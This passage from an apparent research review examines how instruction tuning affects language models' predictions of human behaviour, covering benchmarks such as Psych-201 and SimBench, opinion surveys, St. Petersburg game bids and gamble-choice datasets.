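The results also include counterexamples. All three tuned models were more accurate than their base versions on the number game, the task closest to a typical psychology experiment. Tuning can also worsen predictions when the model has none of a person's earlier answers. When Gemma received only a description of the number game, tuning raised the divergence between its predictions and people's answers from 0.049 to 0.138 (zero is a perfect match). Some of that increase probably comes from sharpening.

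*Improving Instruct Models for Free* (İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss of flexibility, but on classic language tasks, where Sorensen and colleagues had found little harm. Partly reversing instruction tuning made models from several families better at learning from examples in the prompt, though they lost some ability to follow instructions.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested whether models accept statements that contradict what they have learned. Base models generally agreed with the prompt at least as often as their tuned versions did. But the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed 18.1% more than its base version.

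The domain averages also fit poorly with pattern continuation as the explanation. Psycholinguistics had the largest loss, though a person's earlier answers are little help in predicting which word they will associate with the next cue word. Economic games had the smallest loss, even though they include repeated games, where the history matters a great deal. Pattern continuation may explain much of the base models' lead in bargaining, but not most of the loss across Psych-201.

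Plotting the gap between base and tuned models against the number of earlier responses in the transcript could help show whether tuned models make poorer use of that history. If the gap starts near zero and widens, they probably do. If it is already there at the first response, the history can't be its only cause. Psych-201 also includes the one-shot games that Zhu and colleagues collected, but with each participant's earlier games in the transcript. Tuned models did better than base models on these games without that history, so if base models do better on the Psych-201 version, the history is a likely reason.

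### Describing the participant

Researchers often try to make a model's answers more human by giving it a persona, a description of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript. The interview included the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available.

The descriptions made almost no difference to the predictions of either base or tuned models. Their effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse predictions) for the tuned Llama3.2-3B to d = 0.02 for Llama3.1-70B. The result was the same for developmental experiments, where participants' age is known to affect their behaviour.

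Earlier studies had found that personas can produce realistic answers for whole populations. Both results can be true, because even a large difference between groups does little to help predict one person's answer. Suppose 30% of older people and 50% of younger people accept a gamble, and the two groups are equally large. A model that knows only the overall rate of 40% has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.673. Knowing each person's age group improves this only to 0.652, even though the groups differ by 20 percentage points.

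The transcript may also make a participant's description redundant. Once a model has 50 of a child's choices, the child's age may add little. A test on each participant's first response would show whether descriptions help when there is no earlier behaviour to learn from.

A person's own record is more useful. In *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), predictions about individual customers generally improved as the model was given more of their past choices. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), users' histories improved predictions of both their beliefs and their trades. Many models predicted trades better from the record of past transactions than from a summary of the user.

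Descriptions of people also look unlikely to correct rational-agent bias. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o a person's gender and age group, its chain-of-thought predictions still followed expected value almost perfectly. A record of gambles the person had refused would give the model direct evidence against that prediction, provided that tuning had not made it unresponsive to such evidence.

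## SimBench and opinion surveys: when answers vary widely

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the way a whole group's answers will divide, whereas Psych-201 tests predictions of one person's next response. Someone planning a survey usually wants the group prediction. The study covers 45 models and uses questions from 20 existing datasets. Tuned models did better than their base versions on questions where most people agree, and worse where people disagree. This is good evidence that tuned models understate disagreement, but weak evidence about whether they overestimate human rationality, because most of the questions have no rational answer.

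### How SimBench scores a prediction

The datasets cover people in more than 130 countries and include opinion surveys, personality tests, general-knowledge quizzes, moral dilemmas and gambles from choices13k. The main set has 7,167 questions about a study's participants as a whole. Another 6,343 questions, from five of the surveys, are about particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. A model's overall score averages across both sets.

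For each question, Hu and colleagues measure the total variation distance between people's actual shares, P, and the shares a model predicts, Q:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

With two options, this is the gap between the predicted and actual share for either one. They then compare the model with a guess, U, that gives every option the same share:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

On SimBench, a perfect prediction scores 100, and a guess that gives every answer equal probability scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0.

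When people split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero, so Hu and colleagues replace TVD(P, U) with its average over the whole dataset. But this makes a guess of an even split score well on divided questions. Suppose a dataset has two questions, and people split 95/5 on one and 55/45 on the other. Their distances from an even split are 0.45 and 0.05, which average 0.25.

| Prediction | Score on the 95/5 question | Score on the 55/45 question | Average |
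|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 on both | −80 | 80 | 0 |
| 95/5 and 80/20 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The equal guess requires no knowledge of people, yet it scores 80 on the divided question. The overconfident model scores 0 on that question, even though it correctly predicts the majority answer to both questions.

### Where tuning stops helping

Normalised entropy measures how evenly people's answers are spread over the k options of a question:

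H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option is equally popular. For the 95/5 split, the entropy is 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199, and dividing by log 2 = 0.693 gives 0.29. For the 55/45 split, the entropy is 0.329 + 0.359 = 0.688, and the same division gives 0.99.

Hu and colleagues grouped the questions by the normalised entropy of people's answers and compared 13 matched pairs in each group. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement grew and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered the score.

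With two options, an entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76/24. With five, it could mean shares of 50%, 25%, 10%, 10% and 5%. Questions above the crossover, where instruction tuning makes predictions worse, can therefore still have a clear favourite.

The correlation between entropy and the gain from tuning is −0.94, but this is for averages over many questions, and results for single questions vary far more. A regression on individual predictions that also includes the model and the dataset explains only 17% of the variation in error. In that regression, going from complete agreement among human answers to an even spread lowers a base model's total variation distance by 0.25 and raises a tuned model's by 0.10.

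Averaged over all questions, the effect of tuning depends on model size. The published scores include 13 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. The base model scored higher in all five pairs under 10 billion parameters, while the tuned model scored higher in seven of the eight larger pairs. For example, tuning lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 8.8 to −12.0 but raised Qwen2.5-72B's from 13.3 to 27.6.

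The OLMo 2 models also have scores from partway through post-training. The final version adds reinforcement learning, mainly on checkable answers.

| | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Instruction tuning lowered the score at every model size. DPO then raised it by 30 points in the 13B model and by 8.5 points in the 32B model, but lowered it further in the smallest model. The gains in the larger models suggest that preference tuning is not the main reason tuned models predict groups badly. Reinforcement learning changed the scores by less than 2 points.

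The drop from the base model to the instruction-tuned one is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues obtained the two models' predictions in different ways.

### Token probabilities and written percentages

For base models, SimBench ended the prompt just before the answer and read the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. For tuned models, it asked them to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option and used the percentages they wrote.

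They chose these methods because tuned models did much better with written percentages. Many tuned models scored far below zero when they used token probabilities instead. Giving each type of model its best method is sensible for picking the best predictor, but the comparison then measures tuning and a change of method together. With token probabilities for both types, tuning looks much more harmful.

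The two prompts also set different tasks. Giving percentages requires the model to predict other people's answers. The other prompt describes the model as a group of individuals and has it answer the question, so a tuned model may give something closer to its own choice. A tuned model could have a reasonable estimate of how people's answers divide and still put nearly all its probability on one letter.

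This also complicates the explanation for the crossover. Hu and colleagues attribute it to RLHF, which concentrates a model's probability on highly rewarded answers. That can explain why tuned models' token probabilities are so lopsided, but the crossover comes from written percentages. A model that always writes "55% and 45%" puts all its probability on one output, yet the forecast in that output has almost maximum entropy. Tuning would explain the crossover only if it also made the written forecasts more extreme, which doesn't follow from the formula for preference tuning.

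### Separating the helpful and harmful effects

Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of tuning's effect comes from lower entropy in the predictions. They fitted two regressions, both controlling for the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers.

One regression estimates how much tuning changes the entropy of a model's predictions. The answer is −0.11, about the difference between predicting 55/45 and predicting 70/30. The other estimates how the score depends on tuning and on predicted entropy together. At the same entropy, tuned models score 6.46 points higher. For models of the same type, a full unit of extra entropy goes with 15.60 more points. The effects then combine as follows:

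effect through entropy = −0.11 × 15.60 ≈ −1.74

total effect = 6.46 − 1.74 = 4.72

By this estimate, tuning helps overall but would help more if it didn't make predictions less varied. Hu and colleagues think the direct gain of 6.46 probably comes from tuned models being better at following instructions and reasoning about the group in the prompt.

These numbers measure causal effects only if no variable left out of the regressions affects both entropy and the score. Model size might well affect both, and the regressions don't control for it. The direct effect also includes any effect of the measurement method, because every base model's answers came from token probabilities and every tuned model's from written percentages.

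The calculation also assumes that extra entropy has the same effect on every question, which the crossover suggests is wrong. If people split 95/5 and a model predicts 70/30, lowering the entropy of that prediction makes it more accurate. The −1.74 is therefore an average of gains and losses across questions, and a benchmark with more questions that divide people would probably give a larger loss.

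The split between the two effects also cannot show whether tuning pushes predictions towards rational answers. If tuning changed a prediction from 60/40 to 40/60, its entropy would stay the same, and the resulting error would fall under the direct effect.

### Earlier evidence from opinion surveys

Well before SimBench, researchers had noticed that tuned models' survey answers fell in a narrow range. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. Models tuned on human feedback matched the public less well than base models did. One of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%.

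*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on rationality, because it tests whether models' survey answers shift with the wording of a question as people's do. A perfectly consistent person's answers would not shift. The nine models generally failed to reproduce the human shifts, especially those trained with RLHF. This doesn't show that the models are consistent, because a model can also react to wording in ways that people don't.

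In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on survey results could improve the predictions. They collected 3,362 questions with the answers of 22 groups, such as Democrats or people without a high school diploma. They trained base models to predict the share of each group that chose each answer, and tested them on questions from other surveys.

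They scored the predictions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a prediction would have to move along the answer scale to match people's answers, so lower is better. If everyone answers "very likely", predicting "somewhat likely" is a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely". The table gives the distances on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues collected. The last column is the distance that would remain between two samples of the same people.

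| | Equal shares | Base model | After training on surveys | Sampling error alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.031 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Before training on the surveys, the base Llama-2-7B predicted answers hardly better than a guess that every answer is equally popular. Training closed 47% of the gap between its predictions and the sampling limit. The chat version, which had been through RLHF, started out worse than the base version because it gave a high probability to a single letter, such as A. Training spread out its predictions and made them much better.

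The chat model's poor initial predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Suh and colleagues read them from token probabilities, the method that puts tuned models at a disadvantage in SimBench. The evidence also comes from a single model from 2023. But the model's later improvement suggests that RLHF had not erased what the model needed to predict survey answers.

### The objection that base models are only guessing

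On questions that divide people, a model can score well by spreading its probability evenly across the answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They found that base models spread their probability almost evenly.

One question asks for a person's sex, and Americans' answers divide almost evenly. Another asks whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, and most people answer no. Accurate predictions for the two questions would be very different, but each base model's answers had similar entropy on both.

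Much of the variation came from the options' positions and labels. All the models favoured or avoided the letter A to some degree, and many small ones chose it nearly every time. To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the options in every possible order and averaged the results. The base models' normalised entropy was then close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size.

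Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were not consistently closer to the census. Only the largest models clearly improved with tuning. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split across the options on just 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that gives every option nearly equal probability can also seem to resemble a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models best matched people who were lower-income, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the most evenly spread, so a model that gave every option the same probability would also match them best.

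The base models' lead on SimBench's divided questions may have the same cause. In the two-question example, the overconfident model scores 180 points above an equal guess on the question where people agree and 80 points below it on the one where they don't. A benchmark could therefore produce a crossover even if the base models had learned nothing about people.

Most of SimBench's base models beat the equal guess overall, but the best, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 15.9. SimBench prompts also describe the group answering, which gives a model more information than the census questions did. That description may not help much, because when Suh and colleagues included a group's education level in the prompt, the base Llama-2-7B's answers did not move towards that group's answers until the model was trained on surveys.

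A direct check would be to score the equal guess on only the divided questions and see whether the base models beat it. Another would be to count how often each model picks the more popular option on questions that split about 55/45. An equal guess doesn't indicate which side is ahead, so any success there has to come from knowledge of people.

The objection weakens the case for base models as predictors, but it doesn't account for the errors of tuned models. If a tuned model does worse on a divided question than a guess that spreads people almost equally across the answers, its prediction either is too lopsided or favors the wrong answer. The whole crossover would appear if base models were too uncertain and tuned models were too confident.

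### What SimBench can show about rationality

No theory of rationality prescribes an opinion of a president or a score on a personality test. Most of SimBench, and all the other survey evidence on how well models match people's opinions, therefore tests only whether models' answers vary too little. Psych-201 had already shown that tuned models also misjudge which response is most likely, but it did not show whether they err towards the rational response.

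The exceptions are SimBench's 500 gambles from choices13k. In one, machine A pays 26 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise, while machine B pays 21 with probability 0.95 and 23 otherwise. The expected values are 24.65 and 21.10, so a model with rational-agent bias would overestimate how many people choose A. But the question, like Liu and colleagues' prompts, states that the goal is to maximise dollars.

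Hu and colleagues report scores for each dataset separately, but only for the five best models, all of them tuned. Those models predicted people's responses to gambles and moral dilemmas less well than their opinions. Without separate scores for base models, we can't tell whether tuning caused that weakness. We also can't tell from the scores whether the errors leaned towards expected value.

Judging roughly by SimBench's crossover, tuning might make models worse at predicting choices between gambles. The variance of 0.048 worked out earlier for people's shares in choices13k implies an average normalised entropy of about 0.85 per gamble, slightly above the point where tuning starts to do harm. But the crossover pools all 20 SimBench datasets, and Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models usually predicted lottery choices better.

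Hu and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering improves the predictions. A chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's score from 34.6 to 33.1 and left DeepSeek-V3's almost unchanged. They suggest that reasoning makes a model's deliberation too rational to match that of people, who often rely on rules of thumb. This explanation would fit the original choices13k result, but these average scores don't test it because opinion questions dominate them.

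Some of the worst predictions suggest a tilt towards socially approved answers instead. The five best models often did worse than a guess that gives every answer the same probability when predicting belief in conspiracy theories and agreement with manipulative statements, such as advice never to tell people your real reason for doing something unless it is useful. Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from representing people who hold such views. Such a model would overestimate how respectable people are, but it could still predict perfectly which gambles they choose.

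The quizzes could provide further evidence because their questions have correct answers. One question is whether Emily Dickinson is an example of a famous poet. If tuned models overestimate how many people answer such questions correctly and their base versions don't, tuning has made them overestimate people's knowledge. A test of rationality itself would use the 500 gambles to compare the share of people each model predicts will choose the higher-value machine with the share who did, before and after tuning. Both versions would give their predictions as written percentages.

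## Base models in the St. Petersburg game and other risky choices

If tuning makes models overestimate human rationality, base models should show little sign of the error. The strongest evidence that rational-looking behaviour starts before tuning comes from the St. Petersburg game, a gambling puzzle. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play it. Base models often bid at the limit set by the game's mathematics, and their tuned versions did so less often. But these bids were the models' own choices, not predictions of what people would do. Base models predict people's gambles badly, and the little evidence on the direction of their errors suggests that they underestimate human rationality.

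### The game and its 20-flip version

The player pays a fee and flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. The first heads comes on flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ dollars, so every possible flip adds exactly $1 to the expected value:

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The expected payoff of the St. Petersburg game is infinite, so an agent who maximises expected value would pay any price to play, but people offer little. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which bids were low, and they treat amounts far below $25 as typical.

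A low bid can be rational. If a player's utility from a payoff is the square root of the dollar amount, the game is worth the same to them as a guaranteed $5.83.

In one variant, the game stops after 20 flips. Each flip still adds $1 to the expected value. If all 20 land tails, which has a probability of 1/2²⁰, the player gets 2²⁰ dollars, a little over a million. This outcome adds one more dollar, so the expected value is $21.

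For most people, limiting the game to 20 flips should hardly change its value. Under the square-root rule, the value falls by less than one cent. The shorter game never pays more than the original, so nobody should pay more to play it. The two games pay the same unless the first 20 flips are all tails, in which case the original pays at least twice as much.

### What 28 models bid

In the original game, most models' answers resembled people's. At temperature 0.7, 26 of the 28 named a finite price, and the median was $10. At temperature 0, which makes the answers nearly deterministic, 25 did, and the median was $20.

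The results were different in variants of the game. Besides the 20-flip game, Huang and colleagues tested versions in which the models could play 100 times with $10,000, had either $100 or $10,000 to spend, or were assigned an occupation with a low, middle or high income. They called a model "computationally rational" if it bid at a mathematical limit, such as the exact expected value, all the money available or an infinite amount.

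A second set of prompts told the models to calculate the expected value before naming a price. The table shows how many of the 28 models were computationally rational.

| | Plain prompt, temperature 0 | Plain prompt, 0.7 | Expected value first, 0 | Expected value first, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flips (limit $21) | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 plays (limit $100 each) | 15 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | 13 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
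| Three occupations | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Asking for the expected value first made the models follow the mathematics more often in the repeated game and when they had a budget, but 23 of 28 still named a finite price in the original game.

Bidding $21 for the 20-flip game looks rational on its own, but no theory of rational choice supports bidding less for the original, which is the better game. At temperature 0.7, at least half the models bid $10 or less for the original, so at least 12 of them must have bid $21 or more for the 20-flip game. The models may have recalled a typical answer to the famous puzzle, but calculated one when the puzzle had a finite answer. Both behaviors could come from pretraining text.

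### Three pairs of base and tuned models

The matched-pair comparison uses three pairs of Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues compared each pair on seven prompts: the 20-flip game, the repeated game, the two budgets and the three occupations. They ran each prompt with and without the words "Imagine you are a human", which gives 42 comparisons.

They sorted the answers into three patterns: human-like, computationally rational, and "conditionally rational", which covers anything between the other two. A human-like answer changes in the direction that earlier research found in people, without reaching a mathematical limit. This category is strict enough to exclude a model that offers $10 for both the original and the 20-flip game, although the difference in value may be under a cent.

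| Plain prompt | Base, temperature 0 | Tuned, temperature 0 | Base, 0.7 | Tuned, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computationally rational | 17 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Conditionally rational | 23 | 29 | 24 | 31 |
| Human-like | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Tuning made computationally rational answers less common at both temperatures. Most of the shift was to the middle category, and at temperature 0.7 tuning also made human-like answers less common.

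Most of the 42 comparisons at each temperature stayed in the same category. At temperature 0, the main text reports that 30 were unchanged and 10 moved towards the human-like pattern, while an appendix table gives 28 and 12. Of the comparisons at temperature 0.7, 31 were unchanged, 8 moved towards the human-like pattern and 3 moved away from it.

The occupation prompts account for much of that stability, because tuning changed none of their 18 comparisons at either temperature. In the appendix table, tuning moved 12 of the other 24 comparisons towards the human-like pattern at temperature 0 and left 10 unchanged. At temperature 0.7, it moved 8 and left 13 unchanged. Tuning therefore affected the gambling answers more than it affected the answers overall.

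Tuning also lowered bids more often than it raised them. At temperature 0, the tuned model bid less than its base version in 25 of 48 comparisons (including the original game) and more in 5. At temperature 0.7, it bid less in 20 and more in 10. In the original game, tuning never raised a bid, so it moved no model closer to the infinite expected value.

Prompting the models to calculate the expected value first did not reverse the pattern. At temperature 0, 32 of 42 comparisons were unchanged, 10 moved towards the human-like pattern and none moved away. At temperature 0.7, 27 were unchanged, 12 moved towards it and 3 moved away. If tuning taught models to act on expected value, this prompt should have made the tuned versions look more rational than their base versions, but it mostly did not.

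Huang and colleagues may have compared two tuned models in the third pair. The model they list as the base is Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the base models in the other two pairs have names ending in "Base", and the same names without that ending refer to the tuned models.

The main finding holds even without the doubtful model. The occupation prompts produced no computationally rational answers at temperature 0, so the base models' 17 must all come from the other 24 comparisons. The doubtful model accounts for only 8 of those comparisons, so the two undisputed base models must have given at least 9 computationally rational answers in their 16. Some of these could be careless, since the category includes infinite bids as well as exact calculations.

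The choice of models limits the result more. Huang and colleagues left out models that could not calculate the game's expected value, including nine base and tuned pairs from families such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. This makes sense for studying whether models act on a calculation they can do, but the results then show only that some base models behave this way, not how common the behaviour is. Those base models may also have been trained on assistant-style data before their official post-training.

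### Bids are not predictions

A model's $21 bid is its own choice, not a prediction of what people would bid. Huang and colleagues came closest to asking for a prediction when they told models to imagine being human. With the plain prompt, this instruction made almost no difference in the 20-flip game: 26 of 28 models kept the same non-human pattern at temperature 0, and 27 did at temperature 0.7.

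The same instruction worked much better when it followed a request for the expected value, moving 14 models towards the human-like pattern at temperature 0 and 15 at temperature 0.7. One possible reason is that the plain prompt allows only one number, so a model that calculates $21 can report it only as its bid. With a separate line for the calculation, the model can report $21 there and bid a different amount. Some of the $21 bids may therefore be answers to a mathematics problem rather than decisions about how much to pay.

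Even the imagined human in the prompts is "you", and Huang and colleagues never asked the models what an average person would pay. They also collected no human bids on their own prompts, so an overestimate can't be measured. Their results are relevant to prediction mainly because Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own choices and its predictions of other people followed expected value almost equally closely. If base models' choices and predictions also match, a base model that bids $21 would predict that people do too, but this hasn't been tested.

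Other studies of models' own choices don't all find that models are more rational before tuning. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted utility functions to the risky choices of pre-trained, instruction-tuned and RLHF-tuned models. Classical utility theory described the instruction-tuned models best, while the pre-trained and RLHF-tuned models often chose in more complex or inconsistent ways. This suggests that instruction tuning brings choices closer to the theory and that RLHF may undo some of the effect. But a model that fits utility theory well can still be very risk-averse, so it doesn't necessarily maximise expected value.

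Models that choose without written reasoning can look rational by one standard but not by another. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk, answering with a single token. All twelve were risk averse, meaning they would give up some return for more safety. They ranked the investments consistently and avoided options that were worse on both return and risk, but adding an irrelevant third option could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

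### Base models as predictors of gambles

Direct tests on human choices give less support to the idea that base models expect people to be rational. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, tested LLaMA-65B, an early base model from Meta, on choices13k. Their prompt described two gambling machines, set the goal of maximising dollars and asked which machine "you" choose. They used the model's probabilities for the two answers to predict what people chose.

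The model did little better than guessing at predicting which machine people preferred. Its total negative log-likelihood was 96,249, compared with 49,448 for BEAST, a psychological theory of choice. Binz and Schulz had already adjusted the model's temperature to fit the human choices, so overconfidence can't explain the poor result.

LLaMA-65B did not predict people's choices well above chance after its confidence was adjusted, even though it was prompted to maximise dollars. This is hard to reconcile with a strong rational-agent bias, because expected value predicts people's choices in this dataset fairly well, and a model that followed it closely would have done better.

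Binz and Schulz also simulated choices from the model's predictions and calculated the regret, the amount by which a choice pays less than the best available one. People's average regret was 1.24, and LLaMA's was 1.85. An agent who maximised expected value would have had less regret than people. The comparison probably overstates how irrational the model predicted people to be, because adjusting the temperature of an uninformative model pushes its predictions towards 50%, and random choices cause a lot of regret. Even so, the model did not predict that people nearly always take the better gamble.

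Newer base models do better on some tasks. Oh and Gobet published their models' scores on individual experiments from before and after training on human choices. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood for three sets of gambles. The second set is CPC18, from a competition to predict human decisions, and the third is a collection of studies in which people read a full description of each gamble.

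| | choices13k | CPC18 | Described gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 0.62 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B after training on human choices | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

On choices13k, the base models did clearly better than guessing. But their prompts, unlike LLaMA-65B's, included the participant's earlier choices, so a model could do well partly by predicting that the participant would repeat them.

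On the described gambles, every base model did worse than guessing. The models must have assigned high probability to wrong answers or some probability to words that were not among the options. Their poor performance is consistent with the 120-pair comparison, in which tuned models usually beat their base versions on lotteries. But the scores in the table don't show whether the errors favored the option with the higher expected value.

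### How training data can shape choices

Pretraining could push predictions towards rationality, for instance if edited text makes people seem more rational than they are. It can also push predictions away from rationality, even when the text doesn't mention people. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a model with only about 10 million parameters on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its training included no ordinary language, human choices or feedback from raters.

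The equations contained the arithmetic needed to calculate expected values. In one version of the data, the probabilities and amounts were spread evenly. In a second, they followed realistic patterns, with probabilities often close to 0 or 1, as in English phrases about chance, and small amounts much more common than large ones, as in debits from British bank accounts.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the trained model gambles written as equations and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the model. They fitted a regression from these embeddings to people's choices and tested it on gambles not used in the fitting. The table shows how much of the variation in choices the regression explained on the choices13k problems without feedback.

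| Source of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic model, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic model, realistic numbers, half the answers with the wrong sign | 38.5% |
| Same model with random weights, no training | 33.1% |
| Embeddings from the tuned Llama-3-70B, gambles in words | 54.0% |
| Neural network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% |

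Learning correct arithmetic made the embeddings much more useful for predicting people. Realistic numbers added only a little to the score, but they changed how the model represented probabilities and money. Its embeddings for probabilities near 0.5 were close together, while those near 0 and 1 were further apart. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, to this pattern:

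w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here w(p) is the weight given to a probability p in a decision, and γ controls the distortion. When γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. The model's best fit was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people's gains. At 0.58, a 1% chance counts as about 6%, and a 90% chance as about 68%. The embeddings for money also flattened out for large gains and were steeper for losses than for gains, as in people. The other versions of the training data produced weaker distortions.

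A model can therefore learn to calculate expected values correctly and still represent the inputs in a human-like way, so pretraining on rational calculations does not necessarily make its predictions rational.

However, the regression made the predictions. The arithmetic model never chose a gamble or forecast anyone's choice, and the regression could explain a third of the variation even when the model's weights were random. The results show that a model can contain useful information about people, but they don't show that the model would use it when asked.

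That gap was large in the tuned Llama-3-70B. When Zhu and colleagues asked it to choose between the gambles, its answer probabilities explained only 14% of the variation in people's choices, whereas the difference in expected value alone explained 32%. Binz and Schulz found the same gap in the base model LLaMA-65B, where a regression on the model's embeddings cut the negative log-likelihood from 96,249 to 48,002. Evidently, both base and tuned models can predict people's choices between gambles poorly when used directly.

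Weak arithmetic may be part of the reason. Llama-3-70B got the whole-dollar part right in only 21% of cases with evenly spread numbers and 39% with realistic ones when asked to solve expected-value equations. A model that can't do this calculation can't reliably predict which option has the highest expected value. This would also help explain why Liu and colleagues found strongly rational predictions only when models wrote out their reasoning.

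### The missing test with chain of thought

All the direct tests of base models on gambles asked for an immediate answer, so they could have missed a bias that appears only with reasoning. To settle this, a study would have a base model and its tuned version each reason step by step before predicting what people would do, then measure how closely the predictions follow expected value. I found no published study that does this, although one may exist. The closest is a prompt in the St. Petersburg study that asks for the expected value first, but it asks for the result without the steps, and then for what the model itself would pay rather than what people would pay.

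Studies of reasoning that lack matched pairs find that it often makes answers more rational, but not always less human. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that a chain of thought brought models' estimates of game payoffs closer to both the game-theoretic answers and people's estimates. But the estimates of OpenAI's later GPT-5 were closer to game theory than o3's and further from people's. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that eight models lost less in their own choices when they reasoned more, mainly because they drew better conclusions from what they had seen. Neither result shows whether a base model would respond to reasoning in the same way.

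A base model can write out its reasoning if the prompt contains worked examples, but these could create the bias. If the examples multiply payoffs by probabilities, the model will probably copy the method. Researchers could instead take the examples from an unrelated task, give the same ones to both models, and have each predict what share of people would choose each gamble in choices13k. If the base model predicted that most people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value in nearly 97% of problems, as GPT-4o did, the bias would not require tuning. If its figure stayed near the 74% found in people and only the tuned model's was higher, tuning would be the likely cause.

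## Swapping instruction data between models to find the source of bias

In several early experiments, tuned models made less rational choices of their own than base models did, or made errors more like people's. These results conflict with the claim that tuning makes models more rational, but they don't show where the biases came from. A later experiment looked for the source by cross-tuning, or training each of two base models on the other's instruction data. The tuned models' biases depended more on the base model than on the data. But the experiment did not include RLHF and could not detect a shift towards rationality common to all instruction tuning.

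### Stronger biases after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested models for three human biases. In the decoy effect, adding a plainly worse product changes which of the original products a person prefers. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The certainty effect is a preference for sure gains, which they tested with pairs of questions like this one:

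| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 |
| Second question | 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 for certain |

Option A has the higher expected value in both questions, at $800 against $750 in the first and $3,200 against $3,000 in the second. Someone who dislikes risk can still rationally choose B, but only if they choose it both times. The second question multiplies every chance of winning by four, so if $0 has a utility of 0, A has the higher expected utility in both questions exactly when 0.8 × u($4,000) is greater than u($3,000). People tend to choose A in the first question and B in the second, which expected utility theory can't explain.

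The bias score is the share of B choices in questions like the second minus the share in questions like the first. A model that chose B 90% of the time in the second kind and 23% in the first would score 0.67. Zero means no shift, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction to people's. Belief bias is scored similarly.

| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
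|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002, tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| text-davinci-003, tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5-11B, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5-11B, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
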